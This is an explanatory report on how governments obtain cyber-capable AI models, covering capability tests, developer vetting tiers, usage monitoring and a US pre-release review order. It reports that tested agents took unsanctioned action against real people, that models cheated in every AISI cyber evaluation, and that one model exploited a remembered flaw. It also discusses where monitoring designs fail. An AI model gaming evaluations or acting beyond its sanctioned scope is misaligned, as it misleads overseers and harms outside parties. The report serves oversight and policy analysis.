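# Government access to cyber-capable AI models

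## What cyber-capable models do and why governments want them

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them at or near the level of a human expert. Private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, built the strongest of these models and largely decide who may use the least restricted versions. A government that wants such a version usually has to negotiate for it.

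Government access became a pressing question on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a few large technology companies got the model through a scheme called Project Glasswing, along with about forty other organisations. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

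### One flaw, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, gives a simple example in its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found that on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the maker did not know about it, so no patch (a corrected version of the software) existed. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

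OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which the company's security experts asked Astra to break into an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of a computer. They gave it the kernel's source code and standard tools for taking programs apart. The experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws and wrote proofs of concept, small programs that trigger a flaw to show that it is real. It then took no more than 12 hours to turn one flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Afterwards, the experts asked the same model for reports and patches, and told the kernel's maintainers what it had found.

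A criminal gang would have wanted all of that work except the last step. A defender has to understand a flaw well enough to trigger it, both to confirm that it is real and to check that the patch works. This is why people in the field call the skill dual-use. Even the patch helps attackers, because it shows them where the mistake was, and IAPS notes that many systems keep running the old version for months or years.

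The skills of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities overlap only partly. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind Mythos 5, a model with more specialised access, at exploiting them. A developer can therefore, to some extent, offer more help with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

Mostly, though, developers leave the skill in and add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automated filters, and monitor what users do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and anyone can use it, while Mythos is a permissive model, with fewer safeguards, for organisations vetted through an access programme.

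Safeguards miss some attacks and hinder some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test built from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, so a government security team with only the public version may find that the model stops partway through a task.

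### How testers measured the capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

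This network had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which made it easier to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but did not say how it would perform against good defences.

Mythos Preview failed on a second AISI network, "Cooling Tower", which represents operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes in places like power stations and water works. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI received soon afterwards, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones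 in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that, in the same months, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. In the numbers above, GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but not the later version.

AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving. It estimates how long each of a set of shorter exercises would take a human expert, then works out the length of exercise that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because Mythos Preview solved the six longest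 exercises every time and AISI had nothing harder in the set. In tests that AISI ran in 2026, models that anyone can download matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the new models continued the existing trend rather than marking a jump. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support. His evidence included a software-engineering test on which researchers had forecast a score of 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent, and Mythos scored 93. This is weak evidence against a jump, because scores capped at 100 percent leave little room to show one and AISI's exercises test cyber skills more directly. His stronger point is that AI systems had been finding real vulnerabilities since 2024 and that governments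 had time to prepare.

OpenAI's rating of Astra rests on a different kind of test. The company grades its models by the harm they could do, and on 7 August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" grade for Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the grade, a first for any of its models. Either of two abilities is enough:

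- building working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in many hardened real-world critical systems ("hardened" means that the system has extra protections against attack);
- devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, from no more than a broad goal.

One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets the flawed software and the patch, and has to build an exploit. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI does not trust that score much, because in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was supposed to use, recalled a different published flaw from memory, and broke in with that. The company therefore assembled a new set of 20 V8 flaws, all too recent for Astra to have learned about in training. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol,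 and along the way it found and used two zero-days. Shortcuts like Astra's use of a remembered flaw are common. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

The expert-led trials are better evidence, because nobody had planted or published the flaws. Besides the kernel, Astra attacked a widely used browser and after 29 hours could run commands on the underlying computer. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Two detailed trials are limited evidence that Astra meets the "many" in OpenAI's threshold, though an in-house test adds some support. Astra solved ten of 22 challenges on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, while its predecessor solved one. Nearly all of the challenges involved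 zero-days.

Irregular's results are a useful check because the lab set its own challenges. Its largest suite has 226 of them on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This raises some doubt about a grade defined in terms of hardened targets. OpenAI allowed Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. That may explain the gap between their results, or they may define "hardened" differently. Neither has published enough to show which explanation is right.

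In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, the skill of slipping past defences unnoticed, and its predecessor scored 51. Astra's large gains were in finding and exploiting flaws. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so how well these models would do against an alert security team is still mostly unknown.

Newer models have arrived with less public detail. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, the strongest models for cyber work it had released. A successor released in November, Mythos 5.2, is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

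### The public bodies involved

Seven American bodies are involved with these models, and no single federal agency is in charge of them. Two British bodies also come up often enough to need introducing.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War | Intercepts foreign communications; helps protect classified and military networks |
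| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves; keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are already using |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | White House | Oversees agency budgets; sets rules for how agencies buy, use and secure technology |
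| Treasury | US cabinet department | Leads federal work with banks and other financial firms on their security |
| Department of War | US cabinet department, long known as the Department of Defense | Runs the armed forces, including Cyber Command, which fights in computer networks |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce | Tests AI models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers |
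| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests AI models and the safeguards on them |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | Advises British organisations on security and helps them through serious attacks |

CAISI and AISI sometimes work together. In a joint test, they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. In Britain, AISI measures what models can do and NCSC turns the results into advice for businesses.

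### Four reasons for wanting access

"Access" can mean different things depending on what an agency plans to do with the model, and treating it as a single kind of request causes much confusion.

Testing requires deep access for a few users. A small team needs the model before release, with its safeguards off to learn what it can do and with them on to learn whether they hold. The team also needs later versions, since AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks. The tests need a sealed environment because, during one routine evaluation, AISI discovered that the agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. IAPS wants the US government to build up its own testing capacity, arguing that most evaluations still rely on what developers report about themselves.

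An agency that wants to defend its own systems needs something closer to an ordinary software contract, covering more staff and with no end date. AISI has used frontier models this way on a small scale, to search its research platform for cloud configuration mistakes. The model has to read source code, network plans and alarm logs for this work, so the agency must settle where that data goes and who at the developer can see it. The agency will often need a permissive model, because a proof of concept looks much like an attack to an automated filter. The contract should also specify which machines the model may access.

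Helping infrastructure operators means sharing the model, or at least its findings, with people outside the central government. Meserole singles out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because they weren't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. These operators may have nobody on staff who could run such a model. The makers of their equipment may also lack access to it. IAPS observed that Project Glasswing appeared to leave out large manufacturers of industrial controls such as Siemens and Rockwell. The terms of access therefore have to cover who vets a small water company, who pays, and who fixes the flaws the model finds. A government could instead run the model itself and pass on the results, which limits the number of users but requires the operator to give the government access to its systems.

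A government that uses a model to spy or attack wants different things from a defender. A defender reports a software flaw so that the maker can fix it, but an intelligence service may want it left unfixed. The service will also want a model that does not refuse its requests and a developer that does not monitor its use, although monitoring is one of the main ways developers catch abuse. According to IAPS, a state with enough computing power could search on demand for new flaws in the exact software a target runs, instead of keeping a stock of flaws and hoping they still work, as it must today.

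One agency can have several of these purposes. The NSA both protects networks and breaks into them, so its offensive teams could easily use a model it acquires for defence, unless the agreement separates defensive and offensive use and someone outside the agency can check.

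## How developers vet and supervise government users

The company that built a cyber-capable model is usually the outsider best placed to check how an agency uses it, because the company's computers often process every request and it can close the agency's account. At first, Anthropic chose a few dozen organisations itself, while OpenAI took applications and gave more access to those who could prove more about themselves. By October 2026 both had access tiers and application forms, and both asked slightly different things of public bodies than of companies.

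### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applications

Anthropic itself chose most of the first members of Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the other members build or maintain critical software. All of them could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks that reveal a system's weak points). Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that at least two of the organisations with access were in the US federal government.

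On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. These criteria favour suppliers over the public bodies that use their products. A city government rarely maintains code that 100 million people depend on, so it would benefit only when its suppliers fixed theirs.

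On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme that takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access is for everyday protective work, such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access is for people who attack their own organisation's systems to test them and may need to write exploits. Specialized Access, where Anthropic placed Glasswing's members, covers the same kind of testing on systems such as power grids, flight controls and transfers between banks. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic steers most operators to Defense Access.

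Every organisation that applies must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest to certain security controls. Defense Access requires a second login step besides the password, and API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) must be replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require a login method that a fake website cannot capture and will ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

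A government red team has to name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one piece of evidence of skill, which can be testers' professional certificates, published work or a redacted internal test report. A company's in-house red team must supply all of this and also prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with an audit certificate. Anthropic can look up a certificate, but it mostly has to take the agency's word that a test has permission or that the staff have passed background checks.

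Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access in depth. The government therefore helps decide which other organisations, including foreign ones, get the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic also explained in October why it might reject an applicant. It considers whether someone could divert the model to another use and whether the applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It forbids uses such as mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. An intelligence service that wanted to attack a foreign network would need an agreement outside this programme.

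### OpenAI: tiers from the start

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the wording of a dual-use request often does not reveal the user's intent, so the company decided to assess the user as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

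In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added more tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

OpenAI started signing up governments in the same weeks. It showed the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington, and it briefed state governments and members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. In late April, OpenAI promised in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) to open the programme to defenders at every level of government, arguing that trusted defenders had to get these tools faster than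 attackers could adapt. It based the programme's tiers on the principle that a more powerful or permissive model requires stronger vetting, firmer security commitments and closer monitoring.

In September, OpenAI stopped treating American public bodies and companies the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promises to approve every verified government entity in the United States, including state, local and tribal governments, for the lower of its two current tiers. These applicants mainly have to prove that they are government entities, while companies must still persuade OpenAI that they have a suitable use for the model. Under OpenAI's general rules, however, approval is not automatic.

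OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Its two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. By early September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, which it said included defence and law enforcement organisations. Anthropic's caution about contractors for such customers suggests that the two companies would make different decisions about some of the same applicants.

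### Current terms for the newest models

The table gives the terms in force at the start of December for Mythos 5.2 and for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Mythos 5.2 |
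| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems, research on the most severe techniques | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6.2 Astra with the public version's safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced authorised security testing and controlled research on flaws | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals |

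Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 in all three tiers and adjusts the safeguards to each. OpenAI has promised its lower tier, Blue, to every verified American public body, but Blue users get fewer refusals only on earlier models such as GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for them.

All organisations in Daybreak Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but they need separate approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Customers can reach GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen API key would be of little use from any other address.

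Google, the third large American developer, is a launch partner of Project Glasswing and hosts Claude on its cloud. Neither role shows whether Google has a comparable programme for its own Gemini models.

### A city security team applies

Suppose an American city has a security team of five. The city wants help with suspicious email attachments, the hundreds of alerts its scanning software produces, and checking that its water-billing system would survive an attack.

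The team finds a separate application link for governments. The first question on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government entity or is working on behalf of one, and the team answers yes. In a Japanese edition of the form from August, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the next items were a main contact, the applicant's existing relationship with OpenAI, its planned use of the model, and the legal terms. OpenAI may also ask about the team's technical skills and which account it will use. The city describes its alerts and attachments and mentions the billing system.

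The city then promises to use the model only for lawful security work on systems that it owns, runs or has explicit permission to test. Terms that OpenAI used in August also require customers to pay for third-party claims, without the usual cap on liability, if someone misuses their access in breach of the terms. They exempt a government body if the law forbids it to make such a promise. For government customers, the terms also limit access to approved users and to lawful, authorised defensive work.

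OpenAI verifies that the city is a real public body and approves it for Blue. The reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator has to turn them on for the five team members. Each member then has to switch them on before making a request.

The team can now give GPT-6 Sol a malicious attachment and ask what the attachment does, or ask whether a flaw in the scanner's report is real. It could choose GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which is stronger but may refuse the same question. The team still cannot use Daybreak to stage a full attack on the billing system. That requires the Red tier, which the city would have to request separately, and a team of five with no specialist testers might struggle to get it.

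The terms also allow the city to test a nearby town's network with the town's explicit permission, but the city may not let the town's staff use its account or build the model into a service for them. Anthropic, by contrast, treats security work for a customer as "external use", which needs a second approval even when the applicant's own staff do all the work. A state agency that tests systems for its towns might need that second approval too.

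If the same city applied to Anthropic for Defense Access, it could expect an answer in about two days and would get Mythos 5.2. On Anthropic's Team plan, the reduced safeguards apply to every user, so if all of city hall shared one account, clerks would get them along with the security staff. The Enterprise plan lets an administrator limit the reduced safeguards to chosen people.

### Limiting and withdrawing access

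Even after OpenAI approves a user, its system may refuse a request, return an error message, or pass the request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of abuse. OpenAI tells users to contact its support team if this happens to a clearly defensive request. Anthropic also warns approved users that its filters sometimes block permitted work.

When OpenAI suspects that the risk has risen, it can act without closing the account. Its April plan includes blocking more kinds of request, making users prove their identity again, cutting their quotas and moving them to a lower tier. Under its August terms, OpenAI can also set new conditions for continued use or take legal action. Anthropic says less about intermediate steps. It can review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

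Some users lose access under simple rules. If an organisation in one of Anthropic's two higher tiers exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Administrators count towards that number, so a large agency could exceed it unexpectedly. At OpenAI, individuals with Blue access lose it if they stop using a physical security key to log in. OpenAI also removed an unstated number of individual Blue accounts from the programme after finding a fault in its own identity verification process, and asked the people affected to apply again.

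These standard terms give a public body little protection against suddenly losing access. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, a long wait during an attack. An agency that plans its emergency response around one of these models needs either a second supplier or a contract with better terms.

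### What the developer can see

Vetting establishes who a user is, but the developer needs to see the user's requests, often many of them together, to find out what the user is doing. Aleah Houze, a senior OpenAI policy official, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

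A developer can see nearly all activity on its own service. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, which can include prompts, the model's answers and the results of its automated filters. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Mythos and Fable models. Automated systems search the stored text for signs of harm, and Anthropic's verification programme also requires by default that people can review what those systems flag.

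Many customers object to developers keeping these logs. A government security team's logs could amount to a list of its own unpatched weaknesses, stored on a private company's computers. Both developers have offered some customers zero data retention, under which the company deletes the text once it has answered the request. Filters can still check each request as it comes in, but the company can no longer connect one request with another. Anthropic imposed its 30-day rule expecting it to be unpopular and to put the company's business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

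Both companies have since designed a compromise in which software looks for patterns and the company's staff do not read the text:

- With Private Safety Processing, the customer either stores the text itself or holds the only keys to an encrypted copy on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that if the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more.
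- With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text stays in the customer's own cloud storage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems search it for serious misuse and stolen passwords, and they send the warnings straight to the customer. Anthropic's staff do not have to review them.

OpenAI already requires its version for GPT-6 Cyber projects that have zero data retention. Anthropic's version was not yet generally available in early December. In the meantime, eligible customers in Anthropic's verification programme who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

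These designs suit a bank that worries about a dishonest employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. They are weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If an agency's leaders had ordered it, Anthropic's system would send the warning to that same agency. OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened, but it could not tell an authorised test from a real attack using only a category and a severity rating. It would have to ask the agency or use a power it has reserved for severe risks. After giving written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, and its staff can then read what the filters flag.

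Supervision is harder when another company hosts the model. In April OpenAI warned that on such platforms it might know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request, and that it might limit permissive models there. The Daybreak models it lists for Amazon's Bedrock service belong to the older GPT-5.6 generation. On Google's cloud, customers who want Anthropic's reduced safeguards must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and each location. Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so there Anthropic admits only organisations that are already exempt from data retention, meaning it does not keep their records.

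In a government cloud, a separate set of data centres that a provider reserves for public bodies, the developer sees only the records that the provider and the agency agree to pass on. The developer's published rules for commercial clouds are a starting point for that negotiation, but an agency with sensitive work has good reason to ask to share less.

A classified network is harder still to supervise because it has no connection to the public internet. Anthropic's list of places where its verification programme works includes no such network, so an agency that wanted to use Mythos on one would need a separate agreement. The model would still be trained to refuse certain requests, and the agency could run the developer's filters alongside it. But the company would receive no logs unless the agency exported them or let company staff with security clearances work on the network. A developer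 can shut off an account on its own service, but to withdraw access on a classified network it would probably need the agency's cooperation or a licence that expires unless the company renews it.

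## How the US government gets models before release

Anthropic and OpenAI decide through their access programmes who may use models they have already released in some form. The US government wants the strongest models before any release, to find out what they can do and to give defenders a head start. No federal law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, so officials have relied on testing agreements, direct requests and, since June 2026, Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review.

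### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the oldest of these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In early May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

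According to a press release quoted by Fortune (2026), the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before their public release, test them again afterwards and do other research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. CAISI's description of the agreements doesn't mention any role in choosing a developer's customers or release dates.

Some officials wanted to go further. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The order that Trump eventually signed instead covers models before release, regardless of whether governments will use them.

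### How 90 days became 30

A draft of the order became public on 20 May. *Why the White House Halted the Voluntary AI Review Initiative* (Miller, 2026) reports that under the draft, developers would have submitted certain advanced models to the NSA and other agencies up to 90 days before public release. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, but Trump did not sign, amid worries that the review would slow American companies in their race with China.

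Trump was under pressure from both sides. A few days earlier, more than 60 of his political allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had urged him to make the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Most of the White House believed instead that light regulation would win the race, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The news site Parameter reports that the companies wanted a review of only 14 days, but it is a weak source on this because it gets the date of the signing wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had warned about Mythos early on, helped get the order finished, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

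The signed order allows up to 30 days. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the rest of the text was almost identical to the draft. He called the order a win for the administration's safety camp and a loss for the faction around David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI.

The difference between 90 and 30 days is large for developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and customers had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the start of December, so a 90-day review could have taken up the whole time between the two. But the two review periods may end at different points. In Miller's account, the draft's 90 days ended at public release, while the signed order's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its first outside partners. If those partners have it for several weeks before the public does, the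 government's head start on the public is longer than 30 days.

### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which covers unreleased models, gave three cabinet members until 1 August to design the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA).

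Officials first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret makes it less likely that they were in a model's training data, but it also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether their next model will be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

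The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list omits the Commerce Department, which helped design the process and houses CAISI. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the NSA director also has the final say on the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it that way, and objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake if one official both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessments would add time to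 a review of at most 30 days, a delay the Federation considers manageable.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum. The government has to accept rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk that an insider leaks or misuses the model.

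The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before general release. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. A separate section of the order covers access for state and local bodies. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements. Anthropic already reviews applications for its Specialized Access tier with the government, which looks like this kind of joint selection but may have a different basis.

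Under its final clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that even without this clause, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement lawfully. The clause limits only section 3, so agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

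Under a CAISI agreement, CAISI evaluates a model to learn about it, whereas under the order, an intelligence chief's decision can lead to a period of government access and then to access for a selected group of early users. The order's threshold also concerns only cyber capability, while CAISI's agreements cover evaluation more generally. The two routes overlap in practice because CAISI has the testers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect.

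### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June, before the framework was in place, ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

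OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that, according to the company, customers first needed government clearance. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) relays an account of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Together, these reports suggest that the government had real power to decide which customers got access.

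CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got it. A White House official rejected the source's description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the meetings and tests were voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

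The Sol release did not fall under the order's framework, which officials finished about five weeks later. The request to restrict Sol came from two White House offices, and none of these accounts mentions a decision by the NSA director that Sol was covered. The order also describes a developer offering a model to the government, whereas here the government asked a developer to withhold one from most of its customers. Quartz (2026) concluded that the restriction went beyond the order's voluntary review.

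The limited preview was, however, an improvised trial of the trusted-partner stage. OpenAI described it as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI also objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from defenders and other users who needed them.

Critics from different political camps took the episode as proof that the review was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier had shown OpenAI what could happen to a company that fell out with the government. The timing makes this plausible, but the Center has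 no statement from OpenAI that fear of the same treatment drove its decision. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch but accepted the limits because it believed this was the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, so it evidently thought refusing would make things worse. The White House official was right that the order gave nobody the power to block Sol, but a company can still have good reasons to treat such a request as binding.

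### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with invited firms. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies taking part, along with the three that had seen the draft.

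The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House also decided not to publish the framework, which includes the rules for submitting a model and choosing partners, although it is unclassified. Asked about this, the official said the government was not going to "broadcast" everything just because it was unclassified. That is the fullest public defence of the decision, but the official gave no reason for keeping these particular rules private. The White House later declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's questions.

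Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the most detailed account:

- The framework applies to closed models (those whose developers do not let others download them) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk".
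- Developers should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch.
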